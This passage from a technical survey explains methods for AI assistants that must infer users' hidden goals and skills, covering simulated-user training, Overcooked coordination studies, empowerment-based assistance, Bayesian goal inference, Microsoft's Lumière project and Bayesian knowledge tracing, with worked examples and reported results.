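The prediction error is a cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what people did. The score-maximisers were poor predictors and built too fast. The imitator was the best predictor but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated until it reached situations that no recording covered. Adding search made it slightly less accurate at predicting each action but much more realistic over a whole house. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the balance between imitation and search, so the match in speed is partly a result of that tuning.

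They then trained an assistant with each simulated user and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the score-maximisers did worst, and those trained with the users that combined imitation and search did best overall. A developer who chose a simulator by its accuracy at predicting the next action would have picked the pure imitator and probably ended up with a worse assistant.

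The human study used the assistant trained with the best combined model. After a practice build, sixteen participants each built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. How it learned from corrections impressed several participants. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the user broke one or two, it would remove the others.

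The study did not include a PPO assistant, so it does not compare explicit-model with model-free learning in real use. It is also a little unfair to imitation, because apart from the simulated building sessions described earlier, the imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of an expert helping someone. Chat assistants learn from far more examples.

### Varied partners instead of human data

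If building a realistic simulated user is so difficult, it may be better to train an assistant with many unrealistic ones. An assistant that can work with beginners, experts and people with odd habits should also be able to work with a new user. Researchers have argued about this for years using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and receive the same reward for each soup delivered. The cooks put three onions (or tomatoes) in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it.

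In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) predicted that agents trained with copies of themselves would cooperate poorly with people. They reasoned that a program that learns chess by playing itself is trained against strong moves, so an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps it, whereas a partner's unexpected mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players.

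They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They used one half to train a model that imitated human play, for an agent to practise with, and the other half to train a second model that stood in for a human in testing. Agents trained by self-play, or in a small population, did very well with partners trained the same way and much worse with the simulated human. The agent that had practised with a human model did better with the simulated human. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. While its partner was filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand waiting for the partner to deliver soup from the top one.

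The same pattern appeared more weakly with 60 real users, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best in the other two. A human model could also do harm. A planning agent that relied on one imitation of human play got stuck in loops when it cooperated with the other.

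Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model was less predictable than a self-play partner and so made the agent handle more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have made agents more robust, and it hadn't. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

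Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that the population in that experiment had only three members, which may have been too few to stay diverse. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting from different random settings, and save each one at the beginning of training, halfway through and at the end. The separate runs produce different habits, such as which way to walk around a counter, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill. They then freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent to do as well as possible with whichever one it gets as a partner.

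The agent needed to train with unskilled partners to do well. With a simulated human, it helped deliver 10.6 soups per game if it had trained with all three versions of each partner, and 4.7 if it had trained only with the finished versions. The number of partners mattered less. The agent helped deliver 8.4 soups per game after training with four partners and 10.8 after training with 128.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to every other agent, though its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The agent trained with a human model delivered about as much soup as one from a population of 32 agents trained together, but people liked it better. Human data may have made it a more agreeable partner in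 ways the score didn't measure.

This comparison was between 96 artificial partners and a single human model, so it mostly shows the value of variety. Strouse and colleagues also trained that model on less human play than Carroll and colleagues had used. They suggest that an agent trained with many different human models might be better still.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, returned to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted, and illustrated it with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of many buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb. But if Bob has trained with a partner who always presses the same button, he has never seen most of the bulbs and fails with anyone else. He needed to see more bulbs in training, but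 the players didn't need to agree on a convention.

To test whether Overcooked has the same problem, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with one another. They then repeated the experiment, but periodically during training they let the agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and started later practice games from those situations. Each agent still practised only with itself.

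| Kitchen | With strangers, standard training | With strangers, added situations | Gap to own kind, before | Gap to own kind, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely due to unfamiliar situations. The results for Forced Coordination support this, since the gap nearly disappeared. The change closed only 58% of the gap in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, so there may be other causes in those layouts. In Coordination Ring, the agents also got better at playing with copies of themselves, so the reduction in the gap understates how much they improved with strangers.

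They then designed kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Agents trained with themselves invented private signals that strangers didn't understand, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In one such kitchen, these self-play agents scored 194 with themselves and −30 with strangers (wrong deliveries lose points). Added situations raised the score with strangers only to −12. Fictitious Co-Play reached 23, although with a smaller population than it might need. In most of these kitchens, no method came close to closing the gap.

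Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues both found that an agent trained only with itself makes a poor partner for people. Tests with real players showed that training with varied partners can replace human data in Overcooked, so agents there do not need a model of human behaviour to do better, contrary to what Carroll and colleagues suggested. The claim about unfamiliar situations is based on programs playing with programs, so it may not fully explain failures with people.

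None of this shows that variety can replace knowledge of a hidden goal. In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen and know that they are making soup. Only the partner's skill and habits are hidden, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent has a memory that it could use to track them, which would be an implicit user model. Strouse and colleagues say that their method requires a known, fixed reward and does not infer preferences. The method did badly when the recipe was hidden, which is closer to an assistant's usual problem. Gessler and colleagues did not test an explicit model, so that result does not prove that one would do better. A human user could also say what the recipe is.

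### Widening the user's options

An assistant that does not know where someone wants to go can still open doors. Researchers measure how much control a person has over what happens next by their *empowerment*. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state *s* as

```
E(s) = max_p(A) I(A; S_T | s)
```

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about S_T from knowing A. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose the actions. If the effect of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A traveller who can choose freely among four hotels has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, which falls to zero if the assistant makes a non-refundable booking at one of them.

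To use this measure, an assistant needs to know the user's abilities but not their goal. The upper-floor room adds an option only for a traveller who can climb stairs. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

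Their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), works as follows:

1. From the current state, simulate many random sequences of actions.
2. Record where each sequence ends.
3. Count the different end states and take the logarithm. Where positions are continuous and counting makes no sense, use the variance of the end states.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen weight and add it to whatever other reward the assistant has, such as a penalty for collisions.
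5. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning on the total.

They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know which square the person wants to reach. They compared it with an assistant that infers the goal from the person's movements, and with one that knows the goal. These are the results when blocks surround the person in the centre of the grid, with step counts for successful trials only:

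| Assistant | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference was better when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither could make progress. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but the person took two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal. Du and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that when inference gets stuck, the assistant would move the block to increase the person's options.

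Their second test used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program shared the controls but could not see where the site was. Twenty people played 50 games with a standard copilot and 50 with one whose reward included a bonus for empowerment. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the standard copilot and 33% with the empowered one, which made the craft slower and steadier and so gave them more time to steer. Participants agreed more strongly that the empowered copilot made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly after correction for the number of questions.

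This is weaker evidence for ignoring goals than it seems. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing at the right site and could see the player's last 20 inputs, so either could have learned to guess where the player was heading. The experiment therefore tested adding an empowerment bonus to learning from outcomes. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft can reach many places from the air but none once it has landed.

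### Learning which futures follow from the user's actions

Simulating random futures becomes impractical in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which learns from experience how much the user's actions matter. It aims to increase *effective empowerment*:

```
E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_H,t ; s⁺ | s_t) ]
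```

Here a_H,t is the user's action at time *t*, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ sets how far ahead to look. AvE asks how much control the person could have if they chose their actions for that purpose. ESR measures how much their actions matter given how they and the assistant actually behave. It repeats these steps:

1. The user and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
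2. A first network learns to pick out, from a batch of later states, the one that really followed a given situation, user action and assistant action.
3. A second network learns to do the same without seeing the user's action.
4. The difference between their scores estimates how much the user's action changed the chance of that later state.
5. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning to make this difference large.

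Suppose a user ends up in the next room 90% of the time after pushing a door, but 45% of the time on average over everything they might do. The reward for that outcome is log(0.90/0.45), or about 0.69. If the door is locked, pushing it changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The assistant therefore has a reason to unlock the door.

On the grid with two blocks, ESR ended up doing about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In Overcooked, with an imitation of human play as the user, the average rewards were:

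| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, but it beat a random assistant by only 13, 2 and 22 points. The method that inferred the reward did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so ESR's lead over it is little evidence that ESR would beat a method that inferred goals well. The Overcooked results also don't include an assistant that was given the goal, so they don't show how much worse ESR does without it.

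The paper says that ESR works "without assuming a human model", and the algorithm makes no assumptions about what the user wants or how rational they are. But its first network predicts where things will end up after this user takes a given action, which depends on what the user does next. To predict well, the network has to learn the user's habits as well as the layout of the kitchen. The paper describes what the network learns as encoding "which states the human may want to reach given their current action".

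ESR therefore contains a model that predicts the user, and a developer could test it separately. It is less explicit than a list of goals because it mixes the user with the environment. If people often end up at the sink, the network does not show whether they want to be there or the kitchen's layout leads them there. The model shapes the policy during training, as with AssistanceZero, but the finished assistant doesn't use it. The algorithm also needs a user to practise with, which in Overcooked was an imitation of recorded human play.

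Because the measure is based on actual behaviour, it can undervalue options that the user wrongly rules out. If a traveller mistakenly believes that a hotel has no lift and never asks for a room upstairs, the assistant gets almost no credit for making those rooms available until the traveller starts choosing them. AvE would count the rooms immediately, provided the assistant knew that the traveller could reach them.

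The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

```
√E ≤ (β/e) · J
```

where J is the average reward of the users, β measures how reliably they choose good actions, and *e* is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees that users do reasonably well on average. But the proof assumes that users are noisily rational, that every state is reachable, and that what users want is spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not. Far more travellers want to sleep in a hotel bed than in its stairwell, and an assistant that knows this can do better than one that treats both as equally likely goals. The guarantee also covers only the average user, so it offers little protection to the one in ten who cannot climb stairs.

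Some goals require giving up options. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that only tried to preserve options would discourage that decision. In the hotel case, it might keep putting off the booking, since a traveller with a confirmed room has fewer possible futures than one who is still looking.

ESR's other requirements make it hard to apply to language-model agents. It assumes that the assistant can observe the user's actions, that both see the same state, and that the assistant can learn by trial and error with the user. Someone planning a trip or writing a program does much of the work where the assistant can't see it, and would not put up with thousands of rounds of practice. A developer would probably have to train the assistant on recorded work or with a simulated user, and the results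 would depend on how well those represent real people.

### When each alternative is enough

The choice between these approaches depends mostly on what is hidden and how much practice the assistant can get.

| Approach | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes | Real users provide a great deal of quick, reliable feedback, and early mistakes are cheap | Feedback is so noisy that doing nothing looks best, or practice depends on an unrealistic simulator |
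| Imitating expert helpers | Recordings cover most situations the assistant will meet | Recordings are few, or the assistant's own errors lead to situations they do not cover |
| Training with varied partners | The goal is known, and users differ mainly in skill and habits | Only the user knows the goal, and the assistant has no reliable way to find out |
| Widening the user's options | There are many possible goals, keeping options open is cheap, and the assistant knows what the user can do | The assistant can identify the goal reliably, speed matters, or success means giving up options |

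## Estimating hidden goals and skills from behaviour

When none of these alternatives is enough, the assistant has to estimate the hidden fact from what the user does. A developer can build the basic model for this in five steps:

1. List the candidates. These may be goals, such as the folders a user might be looking for, or skill levels, such as "has learned this rule" and "has not learned it".
2. Give each candidate a *prior*, which is its probability before the user has done anything.
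3. For each candidate, state how likely the user would be to take each action if that candidate were true. These probabilities are the *likelihoods*.
4. Whenever the user acts, multiply each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
5. For each kind of help, average its value over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Give the help with the highest average, counting "do nothing" as one of the options.

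### One click

Suppose a file window shows three folders called Finance, Work and Home. The user may be looking for Invoices, which is inside Finance, or for Reports or Slides, which are both inside Work. Based on past use, their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The user clicks on Work. The probability of this click is 0.2 for someone looking for Invoices and 0.6 for someone looking for Reports or Slides.

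| Destination | Prior | Likelihood of the click | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Slides | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column.

Reports is now the most likely destination, but a shortcut to it may not be the most helpful one. Suppose the right shortcut would save five clicks for Invoices, one for Reports and three for Slides, and a wrong shortcut does no harm. The expected savings are then 1.25, 0.45 and 0.90 clicks, so an assistant with room for one shortcut should offer Invoices.

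The click was equally likely under Reports and Slides, so their probabilities remain in a ratio of three to two. An assistant faces the same problem with a traveller who avoids stairs, because someone who dislikes stairs and someone who cannot climb them may act alike. The next section takes up this problem.

If the user's actual destination is missing from the list, its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. The update will then shift probability to whichever wrong candidate best fits the clicks. A developer can guard against this by adding a "somewhere else" candidate with a small prior.

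### The noisily rational formula

The likelihoods are the hardest numbers to supply. A developer could count what users did on the way to each goal, but most combinations of goal and situation will be rare or new. The usual substitute is to assume a noisily rational user and calculate the likelihoods from how good each action is:

```
P(a | s, g) = exp(K·Q(a, s, g)) / Σ_b exp(K·Q(b, s, g))
```

Q(a, s, g) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then pursuing goal *g* as well as possible. With folders, Q could be minus the number of clicks needed. The sum runs over every action *b* the user could take, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

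K is the error parameter. If one action is better than another by *d*, the user is exp(K·*d*) times as likely to choose it. In the file window, opening the wrong folder wastes one click. If K is 1.1, the user is about three times as likely to open the right folder as either of the others, which gives the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in the example. If K is 0, the user clicks at random, so the click is no evidence. If K is 3, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.045, and the click on Work would cut the chance of Invoices from 0.5 to 0.05.

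An assistant whose K is too high will therefore treat a slip of the mouse as near proof of a different goal. If K is too low, the assistant will need more clicks than it should before it can help. K also depends on the units of Q, so a value that a developer fitted with Q in clicks will be wrong if Q is in seconds. The formula makes two equally bad mistakes equally likely, although a real person may make one every day and never make the other.

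### An assistant for hidden goals

Fern and colleagues built a general assistant around this update. It can see the state of the world and each of the user's actions, but not the goal, which the user picks from a known list and keeps until the task is over. In the fullest version, the assistant works as follows:

1. Before meeting any user, it calculates Q for each goal as if the user were working alone, and turns the results into action probabilities with the formula above.
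2. After each action by the user, it updates the probabilities of the goals.
3. For each action it could take itself, it simulates taking that action and then leaving the user to finish alone. It does this for every goal and averages the costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the lowest average cost, or does nothing if nothing would help.
5. When the task ends and the goal is known, it adjusts its action probabilities to match what the user did.

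The last step treats the formula's output as imaginary past observations. If the formula counts as ten observations and gives an action a probability of 0.6, the assistant starts as if the user had chosen that action six times out of ten. If the user then chooses it in only two of the next ten cases, the estimate drops to 8/20, or 0.4. The assistant can therefore be useful from the first task and still learn that a particular person always takes the same route.

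The third step is short-sighted because it ignores the assistant's later chances to help and assigns no value to actions that would reveal more about the goal. An exact solution would have to plan for every sequence of things the user might do, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. Fern and colleagues proved this problem PSPACE-complete, but their proof relies on unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Most people walking towards a door reveal their goal much sooner.

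They also proved that a short-sighted rule does well in a restricted version of the problem. Here the assistant can only offer to help with a particular next step. The user accepts any offer that suits the goal, and other offers do no harm. The rule is to offer the step that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their priors. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability:

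- If the offered step suited at least half of it, the refusal rules out all of those goals.
- If the offered step suited less than half, so did the step the user took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only goals that suit the user's step remain.

The true goal is never ruled out, so if its prior is 1/8, there can be at most three refusals. On average, the number of refusals is at most the entropy of the priors, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), which is about 1.5 for priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With 226 equally likely folders, there can be at most seven refusals in a task. An assistant that knew the goal would have no refusals, so the bound covers all the refusals caused by not knowing it.

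The same argument shows how many extra refusals a bad prior can cause. If the assistant gives a goal a prior of 1/64 when users choose it one time in eight, that goal can cause six refusals instead of three. However, the proof assumes that users never take a step that is wrong for their goal, since one mistake would permanently rule out the true goal. The practical algorithm is safer because it lowers a goal's probability without ruling it out.

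### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested the assistant with twelve computer science students in two games. In the first, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door at a time. It saved 55% of the actions a perfect player would have needed alone. When it kept the formula's probabilities instead of learning from the student, it saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

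In the second game, the student cooked one of eight dishes while the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. The researchers did not let the assistant pour, because pouring could not be undone. A version that waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others saved 54% of the actions, while a version that acted sooner saved 64%.

They then tested in simulations whether looking further ahead would help. In the door game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but took 2.6 seconds per action, up from 0.03. The simulated players followed the same learned habits that the assistant used in its search, which probably made the search look better than it would with people. In the kitchen, searching made no significant difference.

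The third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program already suggested three folders per request, and users reached their destination in an average of 1.37 clicks, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. The hidden-goal assistant added two things. It revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them, and it considered folders that the user had never opened. These are the average clicks needed:

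| Folders considered | One set of suggestions | Revised after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

So most of the improvement over Windows came from the older program, and the new model removed another 10% of the clicks. The test used real destinations but a simulated user, which accepted every suggestion that shortened the route. A real person might overlook some of them.

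In the games, the assistant began by treating every goal as equally likely. In the folder test, its priors combined the older program's predictions with an equal chance for every folder, and the equal chance had less weight the more often the user returned to familiar folders. If these priors or the assumed habits are wrong, users ignore the assistant's suggestions, and the error is easy to measure because every task ends at a known goal. The games also favoured the assistant because the researchers assigned each goal from the list it already had.

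### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Someone working in a spreadsheet has goals that are harder to list, and nobody can calculate the value of every click. Researchers on Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, therefore took their probabilities from experts. *The Lumière Project*, by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes how they first tested whether people could do the assistant's job. Volunteers with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of tasks while experts in another room, who did not know what the tasks were, watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was watching them.

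The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but often only after a period of confusion, and they were usually unsure whether advice would help. Their wrong guesses did more damage than one might expect, because the volunteers took the advice seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more advice along the same lines. With practice, they learned to give less advice, break it into small steps and make it conditional on what the user was trying to do.

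Bayes' rule explains the mistake. If people try whatever feature the advice mentions, they are about equally likely to do so whatever their goal, so the action should hardly change the estimate of that goal. The experts interpreted these actions as if nobody had prompted them. A program will make the same mistake if its likelihoods leave out what it has just shown the user.

The sessions also suggested which behaviour to look for, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, undoing an action or closing a dialog box without using it. The researchers connected these clues in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. Here is a part of Lumiere's network:

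```
user's expertise ──→ wants help ──→ searches menus
                      ↑      └────→ pauses
task difficulty ──────┘               ↑
       └──────────→ distracted ───────┘
```

As an invented example, suppose 10% of users want help at a given moment. Users who want help pause 60% of the time, and the rest pause 20% of the time because they are thinking or somebody has walked in. A pause then raises the probability that a user wants help from 10% to 25%. If users who want help search through the menus 50% of the time and the others do so 10% of the time, seeing a search as well raises the probability to about 63%. Clues also count for less as they age. For some clues, the experts specified how many actions or seconds the clue should count in full and how fast it should fade after that.

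Only some of this reached Microsoft Office 97:

| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| Lasting profile of the user's skills | Yes | No |
| Uses its inferences to offer help unasked | Yes, above a probability the user could set | No, only when the user asked for help |

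The product therefore left out the estimate of whether the user wanted help, which the prototype used to decide when to interrupt. People's reactions to the Office Assistant are weak evidence about how well the full prototype would have worked.

Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often the prototype guessed correctly, and they list learning the probabilities from usage logs as work in progress. Errors in the experts' estimates would be hard to notice in ordinary use because a spreadsheet session, unlike a file request that ends at a known folder, leaves no record of what the user wanted. The program could record whether people opened the help it offered, but this would not show that the help was right, since the volunteers followed bad advice too. A developer would have to test the model in sessions where the task is known, as in the experiment with the volunteers.

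### Tracing what a student knows

A tutoring program often faces a simpler question, which is whether the student has learned a particular skill. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT) keeps two candidates for each skill, "learned" and "not learned". Unlike the goal in the folder example, the true answer can change partway through, because the student is supposed to learn. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, use four parameters for each skill:

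- initial mastery, the probability that the student knew the skill before the first exercise
- learning, the probability that a student who does not know the skill acquires it at each opportunity to use it
- guess, the probability of a right answer without the skill
- slip, the probability of a wrong answer despite having the skill

Suppose mastery is currently at 0.4, slip is 0.1, guess is 0.2, and the student answers correctly:

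```
learned        0.4 × (1 − 0.1)  =  0.36
not learned    0.6 × 0.2        =  0.12

mastery  =  0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12)  =  0.75
```

The student may also have learned something from the exercise. If the learning parameter is 0.15, the probability of mastery rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second correct answer brings it to 0.952, just over the 0.95 at which the programming tutor considered a skill mastered. If the true guess rate were 0.3, the student would need three correct answers to reach 0.95, so a tutor that wrongly used 0.2 would let some students move on one exercise too early.

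The programming tutor taught Lisp and tracked each of its coding rules this way. Its developers first took the four parameters from earlier students' work and used the same values for every rule. Across 158 steps, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at only 0.47, because some rules were much harder than the model predicted. Fitting separate parameters to each rule afterwards raised the correlation to 0.85.

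The test at the end of the lesson gave a second sign of error. All the students had practised until the tutor judged that they had mastered every rule, so the amount of practice they had needed should not have predicted their scores. But students who had needed more practice scored lower (a correlation of −0.52). Corbett and Anderson then tried a revised set of rules, with separate parameters, on 25 new students. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.71, but students who had needed more exercises still did worse on the test (−0.44).

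They suggest two faults in the model that could explain this. First, the model used the same parameters for every student, so the tutor may have overestimated the mastery of slower students and stopped their practice too soon. When they fitted the model separately to students with high and low test scores, average initial mastery was 0.63 for the high scorers and 0.49 for the low scorers. Second, some students may have learned a different rule from the one the tutor was tracking. A student can get through exercises on simple lists with a rule that fails on lists inside other lists, and neither "learned" nor "not learned" describes that student well. But they also note that the test used a different coding environment and that students may have prepared for it differently, so even a valid model might have left some correlation.

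Developers now usually fit the parameters to past students' answers by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between using the parameters to estimate who knew what and using those estimates to update the parameters. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, warn that this method can settle on parameters that are only locally optimal or are degenerate. For example, the slip rate might be so high that students who know a skill usually answer questions on it wrongly.

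Researchers have also worried that different parameter values could make the same predictions, so no amount of data would reveal the right ones. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, argue that the best-known statement of this problem was mistaken. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still treat it as a difficulty. Their software returns a range of plausible values for each parameter, so a developer can at least see when the data leave its value uncertain.

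Some measures of accuracy may not reveal bad parameters. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, compared BKT with four fixed parameters and BKT with parameters tuned on other students' data. Both versions had an AUC of 0.67. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the fixed version's probabilities were off by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for the tuned version. The fixed version also had a higher squared error than predicting each skill's average success rate for everyone. A tutor that stops practice at a set probability needs accurate probabilities, so its developer should check them directly.

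### Neural successors

Deep knowledge tracing (2015) replaces BKT's four parameters per skill with a neural network that reads the student's whole history and predicts the next answer. For 50 skills, it had about 250,000 parameters, compared with 200 for BKT, and it predicted much better than BKT did. In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) proposed four patterns that the network was using and BKT could not: recent answers matter more than old ones, the order of exercises matters, some skills are related, and some students are better than others at nearly everything. When they let BKT represent forgetting, related skills and general ability, it did as well as the network. Later extensions described in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight real datasets.

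Recent data show where plain BKT falls behind. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, followed 4,743 students who had each practised at least one of four mathematics skills eight times or more. These are the AUC scores by attempt at a skill:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.741 |
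| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.760 |

Before the first attempt at a skill, BKT gives every student the same estimate, while the network can use each student's results on other skills. Khajah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between students' accuracy on earlier skills and on the next one, so those results are useful. By the eighth attempt, most of the network's advantage is gone.

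Some of the networks' reported advantage also comes from having more information than the models they are compared with. Saputra gave three models the same information, each student's last 20 answers. The recurrent network had a squared error of 0.1751, and a simple logistic model that only counted successes and failures had 0.1767. A logistic model that also used the order of the answers did slightly better than both, at 0.1739. Saputra did not test plain BKT, but the result suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit from a readable model.

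*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) found that small general language models were a poor substitute for specialised networks. The specialised networks predicted 72% to 73% of students' answers correctly. GPT-4o mini got 59% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, no better than a baseline that ignored the individual student. Serving 100,000 students for a year would cost under $2 with a specialised network and at least $1,230 with a language model. Today's best language models are far stronger than those tested, so the accuracy figures may be out of date.

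A developer who replaces BKT with a network also has to change the rule for when a student moves on. BKT estimates whether the student has the skill, but most networks estimate whether the next answer will be right. With a slip rate of 0.1, a student who has mastered the skill has only a 90% chance of answering correctly, so a rule that requires 95% would never move that student on. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied a threshold of 0.80 to both kinds of model on the same data. BKT reached it for 89% of student-skill pairs. Deep knowledge tracing reached it for only 11%, so it would have kept students practising in most cases, even though it predicted answers better, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.57.

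## When goals, abilities and constraints explain the same behaviour

Bayes' rule can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different behaviour. Suppose someone always walks to work the long way round, although there is a shorter route up a flight of steps. They may like the long way, or they may be unable to use stairs. If they can't use stairs, an assistant that assumes they like the long way will suggest other scenic routes, some with steps, instead of looking for ramps and lifts.

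Suppose the two explanations start at even odds. As long as the short way has steps, either kind of person takes the long way every day, so each trip is equally likely under both explanations and the odds are still even after a thousand trips.

Then the council builds a ramp beside the steps. Someone who could not use the stairs now takes the short way with a probability of 0.9, say, and someone who likes the long way tries it with a probability of 0.1. These are the odds of "cannot use stairs" to "likes the long way":

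```
a trip the long way, before the ramp    1 : 1   ×   1.0 : 1.0   =   1 : 1
a trip the short way, after the ramp    1 : 1   ×   0.9 : 0.1   =   9 : 1
```

One trip in the new situation is more informative than any number in the old one.

If the person keeps taking the long way, the odds become 1 to 9, but only if those are the only two explanations. A third is that the person can't use stairs and doesn't know about the ramp. If "likes the long way" has a prior of 0.5, and the other half is split equally between people who can't use stairs but know about the ramp and people who can't use stairs and don't know about it, then after a trip the long way the probability of a preference is 62%, down from 90% with two explanations. The assistant could rule out the third explanation by mentioning the ramp.

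### Why some ambiguities survive every observation

The ramp separated the explanations only because of the figures 0.9 and 0.1, which are assumptions rather than observations about how people with a certain preference or disability behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant needs such assumptions.

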